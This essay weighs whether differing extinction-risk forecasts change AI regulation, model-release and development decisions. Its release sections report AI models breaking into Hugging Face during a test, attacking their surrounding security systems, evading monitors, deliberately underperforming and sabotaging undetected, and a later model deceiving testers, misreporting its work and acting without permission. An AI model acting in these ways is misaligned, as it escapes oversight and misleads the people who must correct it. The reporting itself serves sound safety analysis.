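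Whether a rule is worthwhile depends on its cost divided by r, the fraction of the extinction risk that the rule removes. If we again value the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, a rule is worthwhile at both 0.38% and 3% when this ratio is below $13 trillion, only at 3% when it is between $13 trillion and $102 trillion, and at neither when it is higher. A cheap rule can therefore be worthwhile only at 3% if it removes very little of the risk, while an expensive rule can be worthwhile at both estimates if it removes enough.

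### What the existing laws depend on

In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, with a broad safety law for the most advanced AI models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the state's RAISE Act, uses the same two figures, and Illinois's law closely follows those of both states. A federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with one for the speed of large computing clusters, according to Akin's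 *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

A developer can therefore use its computing records and accounts to tell whether these laws cover it, without estimating the chance of extinction. Its models' capabilities matter once it is covered. New York requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", and what they do if it does. The developers choose the thresholds themselves.

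The definition of catastrophic risk involves some judgement of likelihood, since it covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. But the risk it describes is of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. In the institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters were no less worried than experts about harm on roughly this scale. Someone who switched from the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters' 0.38% would have no reason to apply these laws differently.

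The extinction estimates could still influence whether legislators pass such laws, but they are clearly not the only influence. California's bill included independent audits from 2030 until the legislature removed them in September 2025. Illinois adopted audits ten months later, although legislators in both states could read the same forecasts.

### What the rules might cost

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) estimates the law's cost to the state. The emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, may need a few million dollars a year. The technology department might spend hundreds of thousands a year on advising which developers the law should cover, and enforcement could cost at least another few hundred thousand. If the total is $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years, the law has to remove only about one part in 260,000 of the extinction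 risk to justify the state's spending if that risk is 0.38%, or one part in two million if it is 3%.

The companies' costs are harder to establish. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suggests that AI laws of all kinds could cost billions of dollars across the economy, but it calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". The post also describes an exercise in which three AI chatbots acted as compliance officers at companies subject to a California privacy law and the proposed federal reporting rule. According to the LessWrong copy of the post, the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than the official estimates. Their predictions are weak evidence about actual costs, but an official estimate could easily be several times too low, and an error that large would matter as much as the gap between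 the two forecasts.

In place of firm estimates, the next table uses assumed costs for ten years of each rule:

- Incident reports and published plans cost each of 20 developers $5 million a year.
- Outside audits cost each of the 20 developers another $25 million a year.
- Licensing delays AI investment by three months. At Lashkari's estimate of 1% of GDP, which current investment probably exceeds, this is $310 billion a year. If the money would otherwise earn 10% a year, the delay costs almost $8 billion a year.
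- A limit on computing power lowers US economic growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. By the tenth year, output is 1% lower than it would have been.

The table shows the r each rule needs. The last two columns are for rules that stop having any effect by 2050, so they use the tournament's medians for 2050 instead of 2100.

| Rule | Ten-year cost | r needed at 0.38% | r needed at 3% | To 2050, superforecasters (0.03%) | To 2050, AI experts (1.1%) |
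|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and published plans | $1 billion | 0.008% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Outside audits | $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.005% | 0.5% | 0.013% |
| Licensing | $78 billion | 0.6% | 0.08% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Limit on computing power | $1.7 trillion | 13% | 1.7% | 167% (impossible) | 4.6% |

The rules could come to cover more developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the states keep that threshold, the rules will cover more models, many of which may no longer be among the most dangerous.

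### Reports and published plans

California requires large developers to publish a safety plan, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that parts of the European Union's AI Act also require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

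Much of this is already common practice. In a letter supporting California's bill, the AI company Anthropic wrote that it and many of its competitors already publish safety plans and reports on their models. That keeps the additional cost low, but it also limits the law's benefit, because companies would do some of this work anyway. Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, companies might cut back their safety work and disclosure as competition grows. So r depends on how much of that work they would otherwise drop, and on whether a maximum fine of $1 million would stop them. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

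If the law prevents much cutting back on work that reduces extinction risk, that benefit easily justifies it at both the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. For example, if it prevents a 1% chance that companies abandon work that removes 5% of the risk, r is 0.05%, about six times what is needed at the superforecasters' estimate. If companies would have kept up the work anyway, r is close to zero and the extinction risk doesn't justify the law at either estimate.

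Indirect costs could make the decision depend on whose estimate is used. Suppose the rules remove 0.1% of the extinction risk. That reduction is worth $13 billion at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and $102 billion at the experts' estimate of 3%. The direct cost of $1 billion is far below both, so on that cost alone the rules would be worthwhile at either estimate. But if caution or paperwork reduced the value of US investment in AI by just 0.5%, that would add $15.5 billion to the cost over ten years, and the rules would be worthwhile only at 3%.

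Every three months, California's bill requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Business groups that opposed the bill warned of a more direct danger, that criminals or foreign governments might steal this information. If that happened often enough, r could be negative. The groups also objected that the revenue threshold leaves out small companies with powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The legislature had raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spares smaller companies the heaviest duties but presumably also lowers r.

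Even so, the case for reporting depends less on the risk of extinction than the case for any other rule. A reporting system that costs $1 billion over ten years pays for itself if it prevents one incident that causes $1 billion in damage, the threshold for a catastrophic risk under the state laws.

Incident reports could also help show which forecast is closer to the truth. Suppose a government gives the two forecasts equal weight and is considering a $3 trillion measure that removes 10% of the risk. The measure is worth $5.7 trillion on average, so the government would adopt it, but it would lose about $1.7 trillion if the lower forecast of 0.38% is right. Finding out first would be worth about $850 billion, because the government sees a 50% chance of that loss. If ten years of incident reports provided even 1% of that value, they would be worth $8.5 billion. Reporting is more useful when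 the forecasts are further apart, provided that the incidents help show which is closer to the truth.

### Outside audits

Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent third-party audits from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits of whether developers were following their own safety plans. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* analysis says these audits would have started only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

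An audit of this kind can reveal that a company is breaking its promises, but it does little if the promises were weak to begin with. Its benefit should also include only what it adds to published plans. Suppose that following the plans fully would remove 5% of the extinction risk, that companies fall 10% short of this without audits, and that audits correct half the shortfall. Audits would then remove 0.25% of the risk, about six times the reduction needed if the extinction risk is 0.38%.

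Under less favourable assumptions, the decision depends on whose forecast is used. If companies fall only 1% short and audits correct a fifth of that, r is 0.01%. This is twice the minimum needed to justify audits using the experts' number, but only about a quarter of the minimum using the superforecasters' number. Nobody can currently measure companies' shortfall this accurately, so people will probably decide about audits on other grounds, such as whether they trust companies to report on themselves. People with very different estimates of extinction risk could easily agree about that.

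### Licences for the largest training runs

A licensing system would let officials examine a planned training run and refuse permission. Paying the officials would cost little compared with the delays. Licensing could also protect established companies from new competitors that can't afford lawyers or delays, and the table's $78 billion doesn't include this effect on competition.

At that cost, the choice between the two numbers matters if licensing removes between 0.08% and 0.6% of the extinction risk. Someone who thinks officials could recognise most of the dangerous systems and would refuse to license them presumably expects more than 0.6%, and so should support licensing at either number, while someone who thinks officials could hardly ever recognise them should reject it at either. The choice is more likely to change the decision if developers can move abroad. If four-fifths of the risk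 that licensing prevents reappears in other countries, licensing has to remove five times as much risk at home to have the same overall effect, so the choice matters if it removes between 0.4% and 3% there. Many people might expect an effect in that range.

British experience suggests that licensing decisions often don't depend on an estimated probability. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), normally reserves licensing for activities that could endanger many people if managed badly, such as making explosives or running nuclear plants. But *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, describes an exception. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities. The historical risk of death was low, but the public expected very high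 standards from organisations that look after children.

### Limits on computing power and open release

A limit on computing power could cost far more, because it would prevent companies from building some systems at all. If it slowed US growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, it would have to remove 13% of the extinction risk to be worthwhile if that risk is 0.38%, or 1.7% of it if the risk is 3%. If it slowed growth by a full percentage point a year, it would cost about $17 trillion. Even removing the entire risk would not justify that cost if the risk is 0.38%, and the limit would have to remove about 17% of the risk if it is 3%.

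The two forecasts could quite plausibly lead to different decisions here, because someone could reasonably expect a limit to remove 5% of the risk. But a high cost doesn't guarantee that they will. A limit that every major country enforced might remove 20% of the risk, so the $1.7 trillion version would pass under both forecasts, while a limit in the United States alone might remove only 1% and fail under both. The likely cooperation of other countries may therefore matter more than which forecast is right.

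The effect could also fade as developers learn to do more with less computing power. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, argues that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that rules based on it could miss capable models that need less of it. This is a minor problem for a reporting rule, since officials can lower the threshold later, but a more serious one for a limit, which costs the economy money every year even if it no longer prevents anything dangerous.

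Limits on open release apply to developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run and modify the model, and the developer can't take it back. A ban can remove at most the risk that openly released models cause. If they account for a tenth of the extinction risk, a fully effective ban is worth at most $1.3 trillion if the total risk is 0.38% and $10 trillion if it is 3%. If four-fifths of that tenth comes from models released abroad, an American ban is worth at most $260 billion at the lower risk and $2 trillion at the higher one.

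The main harm from a ban would be the loss of free models that researchers and small companies use, and of the competition those models give the largest developers. ITIF warned that even a duty to report could burden open-source projects more than others, since they often have no single owner. A ban costing $50 billion a year, or $500 billion over ten years, would pass a cost-benefit test at both risk estimates if it could stop every dangerous release, but only at the 3% estimate if it could stop only the American ones.

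All these comparisons assume that a rule affects the risk up to 2100. A law in force for ten years might change how companies build AI for much longer, or it might be obsolete by 2050. If it is obsolete by then, even cheap rules are harder to justify at the superforecasters' estimate. To be justified, audits would have to remove 0.5% of the risk at the superforecasters' estimate, but only 0.013% at the experts'. The $1.7 trillion limit on computing power would not be justified at the superforecasters' estimate even if it removed all the risk up to 2050.

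### How regulators limit other hazards

Besides using cost-benefit analysis to decide when a risk calls for action, HSE limits how much risk people may impose on others, whatever the benefits. For a member of the public, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Below 1 in a million a year, HSE considers the risk "broadly acceptable" and doesn't usually ask for further action unless reasonable measures are available. Between these levels, people may continue the activity if they keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

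We can compare the tournament's forecasts with these limits by spreading each risk evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1 in 20,500 a year, and the experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,600. Since extinction would kill nearly everyone, these are also roughly each person's yearly risk of dying from it.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents at a single industrial site that kill 50 or more people. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a 2026 consultation draft from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, proposes a stricter limit for nuclear sites.

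| Limit | Highest yearly risk | 0.38% (1 in 20,500) | 3% (1 in 2,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE: an accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Below | Above |
| HSE: death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Below | Above |
| ONR draft: an accident that kills 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | Above | Above |
| HSE: broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | Above | Above |

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year amounts to a risk of 0.78% by 2100, which is between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3%. If the risk is 3%, AI developers would have to cut it by about 74% for their work to be tolerable. If it is 0.38%, they could continue, but would still have to take reasonable precautions.

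The first row of the table understates the risk of AI killing at least 50 people, because it counts only extinction. The superforecasters' 2.13% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity comes to about 1 in 3,700 a year, which is above HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 even without counting smaller accidents. Their estimates would also put each person's annual risk of being killed by AI above the limit of 1 in 10,000 if the average catastrophe short of extinction killed more than about 23% of people.

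HSE's withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers chemical sites, extends the limit for 50 deaths to larger accidents by lowering it in proportion to the number killed. An accident that kills 5,000 people must be 100 times less likely than one that kills 50. For the deaths of eight billion people, this gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year, and both groups' estimates are millions of times higher. But the original limit came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and HSE considers it directly applicable only to major industrial installations. Extending it to human extinction shows that an eightfold gap makes little difference under such a rule, but it doesn't show what level of extinction risk people would tolerate.

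Spreading the risk evenly over time is also misleading, since neither group expected it to be constant. Dividing it using the tournament's medians for 2030 and 2050 is rougher but more realistic.

| Period | Superforecasters, yearly risk | AI experts, yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

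On these figures, both groups put the present risk below the limit of 1 in 10,000, and the superforecasters put it below the broadly acceptable level too. After 2030, only the experts' figure is above the limit. A regulator who waited until then could act too late, because the precautions may take years to develop. ONR's draft warns against justifying a period of high risk only by averaging it over a longer one. The same reasoning suggests that a low average up to 2100 wouldn't justify a few very dangerous years around the arrival of powerful AI.

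The tournament's forecasts cover every AI developer in the world, while HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more applies to a single site. If four equally dangerous companies caused all of the experts' 3%, each would impose a risk of slightly less than 1 in 10,000 a year and could claim to be within the limit for individual deaths, even though together they would exceed it almost fourfold. A regulator would have to limit the total risk and divide that limit among the companies, which is difficult when some are in other countries.

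HSE treats the limits as guidelines and says they "rarely bite", because most British industries are much safer than the limits require and public concern often matters more. It also believes that society finds some risks unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. If extinction is one of those risks, a 0.38% chance and a 3% chance would both be unacceptable.

Even in the tolerable range, British practice requires a company to adopt a precaution unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The withdrawn guidance mentions a suggestion that the cost could be up to ten times the benefit when the risk is close to the upper limit, but says it is unclear how this factor should change with the level of risk. For the $3 trillion measure with an r of 10%, the cost is about 2.3 times the benefit at 0.38%, so a regulator who accepted a factor of three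 would require the measure at both forecasts.

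## Would the decision to release a particular model change?

The tournament's forecasts for 2100 are of little help in deciding whether to release a particular model, because most of the AI systems they cover will probably be far more capable than anything a company could release today. Someone could accept the experts' 3% and still believe that every model released this decade is harmless, or accept the superforecasters' 0.38% and still think that one model is too dangerous to release, for example because it has just broken into another company's computers.

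A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how the model behaves and how much its release would add to the total risk. It would add less if rivals already sell an equally capable model. Withholding the model would not remove all of the risk, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### Thresholds and safeguards

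OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rules for the company's 2026 releases. Its thresholds describe a model's abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability this closely only if it can identify a way for the ability to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be measurable in tests, impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible.

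OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the "High" level, which means the model could make existing dangers significantly worse. If a model could create a new kind of danger, it is at the "Critical" level, and OpenAI requires safeguards while still developing it. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

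As with the state laws, superforecasters and experts have little reason to disagree about having thresholds at this level, which is far below what the tournament counted as a catastrophe.

Other developers' policies have similar parts, though every policy is different. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for when to test models and intentions to test them in ways that don't underestimate their abilities. OpenAI covers its legal duties in California and the European Union separately, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

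### Two decisions in September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had not yet shown that Astra was that capable. The company still expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

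By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. The model also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of an operating system.

The outside evidence was more mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted more proof before accepting a stricter classification could have cited the lack of a successful attack.

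OpenAI's rules allow a release if the safeguards are good enough, so the classification did not settle whether to release Astra. The safeguards had to protect against both attackers using the model and the model attacking something without permission. In tests with prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

OpenAI tested for the second danger using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. It gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

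OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told it to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI's management nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September.

Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* gives a probability of extinction. The catastrophes OpenAI considered in its cyber planning were smaller and more specific: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions.

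OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. The model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*).

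None of these reasons is an estimate of extinction risk either, and OpenAI had little need for one, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product even if it could never hurt anyone. Shelving the model also had a downside, since it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. Someone who puts extinction risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% might weigh that trade-off somewhat differently, but both would count the test results against release.

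### Where a prior comes in

A company's decision to release a model can depend on a probability that the company never cites. OpenAI has to decide how much evidence is enough to classify a model as Critical, and when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Someone who already thinks AI systems are likely to be dangerous will presumably demand more evidence of safety before approving a release.

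*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. People can agree on every test result in a safety case and still disagree about what counts as acceptably safe.

The standards can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising its framework in August and that its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Whether the monitoring is worth that overhead depends partly on one's prior, which is how likely one thought it, before any tests, that the model would misbehave.

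Bayes' rule combines a prior with a test result. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a test result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. If a test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16.

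Suppose, for illustration only, that 0.38% and 3% were prior probabilities that a given system is dangerous, and that a company refuses to release any system if testing leaves that probability above 10%. Expressed as odds, the priors are 0.0038 and 0.031, and the threshold is 0.111. With the 0.38% prior, a warning raises the odds to the threshold only if a dangerous system is about 29 times as likely as a safe one to trigger it, compared with about 3.6 times as likely with the 3% prior.

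| Likelihood ratio of the warning | Probability of danger, prior 0.38% | Probability of danger, prior 3% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 5.8% | Release under both |
| 16 | 5.8% | 33% | Refuse only at 3% |
| 50 | 16% | 61% | Refuse under both |

Under the lower prior, a system that fails the test has only a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, even though the test is fairly good. This is because most of the systems it flags are safe. Of every 100,000 systems, 380 are dangerous, and the test flags 304 of them, but it also flags 4,981 of the 99,620 safe systems.

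The prior changes the decision only when the likelihood ratio is between about 3.6 and 29. In that range, the company would do better to run another test than to argue about the prior. Suppose a system has failed the test with a ratio of 16. If a second, independent test gives a warning with a ratio of 5, the combined ratio is 80 and the company should refuse release under both priors. If the second result is five times more likely from a safe system, the combined ratio is 3.2 and the company can release under both.

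The ratios multiply only if the tests are independent. GPT-6.1 Astra both exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. If each finding had a ratio of 6 and they were independent, their combined ratio would be 36, enough to refuse release under both priors. But training the model to be more persistent might have caused both problems. In that case, the second finding adds little, the combined ratio stays closer to 6, and the decision depends on the prior.

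Outside tests are more likely to be independent of the developer's own. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, although OpenAI's tests had suggested that Astra was better at respecting limits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, that will independently evaluate its models' alignment (whether they act as people intend), safeguards and monitoring.

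Nobody knows these likelihood ratios well, because nobody has a large collection of known dangerous and safe systems on which to try the tests. People have to estimate the ratios, and their general view of AI can affect those estimates too. Someone who expects dangerous systems to hide their intentions will find a clean result less reassuring. If half of all dangerous systems would always recognise a test and behave well, a clean result could never be more than twice as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one, however often researchers repeated the test. OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card six days after the release, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

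### How strict should the limit be?

The 10% limit in the example is also a choice. It makes sense if a dangerous system would do about ten times as much damage as refusing to release it would cost. For instance, the damage might be $500 billion, which OpenAI would call severe, and the lost benefits of release might be $50 billion. If the lost benefits were only $5 billion, the limit should be 1%.

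At that stricter limit, someone who starts at 0.38% would release a system unless a test gave a warning at least 2.6 times likelier to come from an unsafe system than a safe one, while someone who starts at 3% would withhold it until the test results were at least three times likelier to come from a safe system. OpenAI's precautions in August, when it could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical, were closer to the second approach, although they concerned the model's capabilities rather than whether it would misbehave.

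The tournament's medians for 2030 are a better starting point for estimating the chance that one current model will cause extinction than 0.38% or 3%, neither of which is realistic. The 2030 medians are still unreliable, and they cover all models released by then. Suppose one major release accounts for a tenth of that risk. If American lives are valued as before, the expected loss is $340 million on the superforecasters' median and $68 billion on the AI experts'. The benefits of a release worth $50 billion would therefore exceed the expected loss only on the superforecasters' median.

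But even mildly reassuring evidence would be enough to overcome the experts' objection. If the model's test results were 1.4 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one, the expected loss based on the experts' forecast would fall below $50 billion. A company that refused to release the model because of the forecast alone would be ignoring better information from its own tests.

### Releases that can be undone

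Companies can also release a model in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

It later did something similar with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a few vetted customers received it on 5 November and that others would follow in the coming weeks. Withholding it completely would have had a drawback, because researchers had already used it to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had begun to fix.

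While a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can add safeguards, cut off a customer or switch the model off. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. But switching a model off doesn't return stolen data or repair damaged systems, and the developer has to notice the problem first. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it happened. Outsiders may also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, and CNA reports that some groups are trying to do this.

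A developer that publishes the model's weights gives up these options, and users can remove the monitoring and train the model not to refuse requests.

In an invented example, releasing a model would bring $10 billion of benefits either way, and a dangerous model would do $500 billion of damage if nobody could withdraw it. A developer that hosts the model can withdraw it in time to prevent nine-tenths of the damage. Tests have given no evidence about whether the model is dangerous, so the priors stay at 0.38% and 3%.

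| Type of release | Expected damage at 0.38% | Expected damage at 3% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | $0.19 billion | $1.5 billion | Release under both |
| Open weights | $1.9 billion | $15 billion | Release only at 0.38% |

Irreversibility doesn't always make the choice of prior matter more. If a dangerous open model could do $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage would exceed the benefits under both priors. If tests had already found strong signs of danger, people with different priors could disagree about the hosted release instead. But if a model passed its tests with unremarkable results, they are more likely to disagree about publishing the weights than about the hosted release.

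Hosting the model first can also produce evidence that reduces the disagreement. Suppose that if a model is dangerous, a month of monitored use has a 70% chance of revealing it. If the month reveals no danger, someone who began at 3% should lower their estimate to about 0.9%. The expected damage from publishing the weights is then $4.6 billion, less than the $10 billion in benefits, so the developer could publish them under either prior.

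This works less well if dangerous models are good at hiding. If a dangerous model had only a 10% chance of showing signs of danger within a month, a month without such signs would lower the 3% estimate only to 2.7%. The expected damage would still be more than $13 billion, and publishing the weights would still be justified only at the lower prior. Astra's ability to evade monitors when told to is a reason to take this possibility seriously, even though OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

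## Would the choice to build or delay far more capable AI change?

Governments and companies could also delay building AI far more capable than today's, or not build it at all. People might then miss out on decades of faster economic growth and better medicine, which could be a much greater loss than any from audits or licences. The break-even probability for this decision is the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in return for those benefits. As with the other decisions, the two forecasts lead to different choices only when that probability is between 0.38% and 3%.

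### The price of faster growth

Before his work on safety spending, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, modelled this choice in a paper that a journal published the following year. People can adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone as soon as they use it. If W₀ is expected welfare without the AI and W₁ is expected welfare with an AI that turns out to be safe, the highest acceptable risk is

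δ* = 1 − W₀ / W₁

If safe AI would make welfare 5% higher, for example, δ* is just under 5%.

The welfare gain from faster growth depends mainly on risk aversion, θ. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before. At θ = 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last, and at θ = 3 a quarter as much, so even infinite wealth has a limited value. Jones sets the scale by assuming that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person.

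He calculates the limit for an AI that brings 10% growth and for one that immediately makes consumption infinite. He also considers what happens if the AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Risk aversion (θ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
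| 3 | 1.9% (flips) | 2.6% (flips) | 27% | 27% |

Only two of the twelve limits are between 0.38% and 3%, both at θ = 3 and without health benefits. At θ = 2, the AI is worth using under both forecasts. Solving Jones's equation for other values of θ shows that, with 10% growth and no health benefits, the forecasts lead to different choices when θ is between about 2.4 and 6.2.

Even small health benefits can remove the disagreement. At θ = 3, an AI that lowered the death rate by just over 2%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to about 102, would be worth a 3% chance of extinction. Jones explains that longer lives offset the risk of death directly, whereas people who are already rich gain less and less from extra consumption.

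However, Jones's limits apply to an AI that people could use, so the later survey's medians for a world with AGI by 2070 (1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts) are probably a fairer comparison, despite that survey's flaws. The 4.9% limit at θ = 2 is between those figures, so the choice in Jones's middle case depends on whose forecast is right.

Jones also tries giving future generations more weight. Without health benefits, the limits for infinite consumption fall to 3.1% at θ = 2 and 0.9% at θ = 3. With health benefits, they rise above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. He illustrates this with a world where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction for that. Many people would see this as a reason to distrust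 the planner's method rather than accept the risk.

In a simpler version of the model, the danger lasts as long as the AI is running, and people choose when to switch it off. They should stop once a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, that threshold is ten, compared with a value of six today. At θ = 1, they run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a total risk of 33%. At θ = 2, they stop after 4.5 years with a total risk of 4%, and at θ = 3, after 2.4 years with a total risk of 2%.

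If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never switch the AI on, whatever θ is in this range. The turning point is about 1.7% a year. Spread evenly to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate is about 0.005% a year and the experts' is about 0.04%, so both groups would switch it on. The gap would change only how long they ran it. At θ = 2, the superforecasters would run it for 57 years and the experts for 36.

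Those durations are probably too long, because Jones assumes that the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) allows for 2% growth without AI, which reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15 in the case closest to θ = 1.

### Why a similar model gives much stricter limits

Growiec and Prettner compare a world where people stay in control and the economy grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over and growth is much faster. In the version closest to Jones's, the takeover either kills everyone immediately or leads to permanent prosperity. They calculate the highest tolerable risk at growth rates from 5% to 40% and discount rates from 0.2% to 5%.

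| Risk aversion (θ) | Limit with 30% growth and 3% discounting | Lowest and highest limits in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | 22% to any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 5.5% to 91% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.05% to 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.0001% to 0.0013% |

(One sentence in their paper gives the limit at θ = 1.5 as 0.0028%. Their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

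None of these limits is between 0.38% and 3%, so in this grid the choice depends on θ and not on the gap between the forecasts. But the grid's values of θ are widely spaced. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, the paper's equations give limits between the two forecasts when θ is between about 1.28 and 1.47, and nobody can estimate humanity's risk aversion precisely enough to rule that range out.

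The gap can also matter if the danger comes later. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that starts with good goals but causes extinction after 50 years because nobody can correct it. At θ = 1.5, with the same growth and discounting and almost no risk of immediate extinction, the planner would tolerate a 1.24% chance of this, because people would first enjoy 50 years of rapid growth and discounting would reduce the weight of the later loss.

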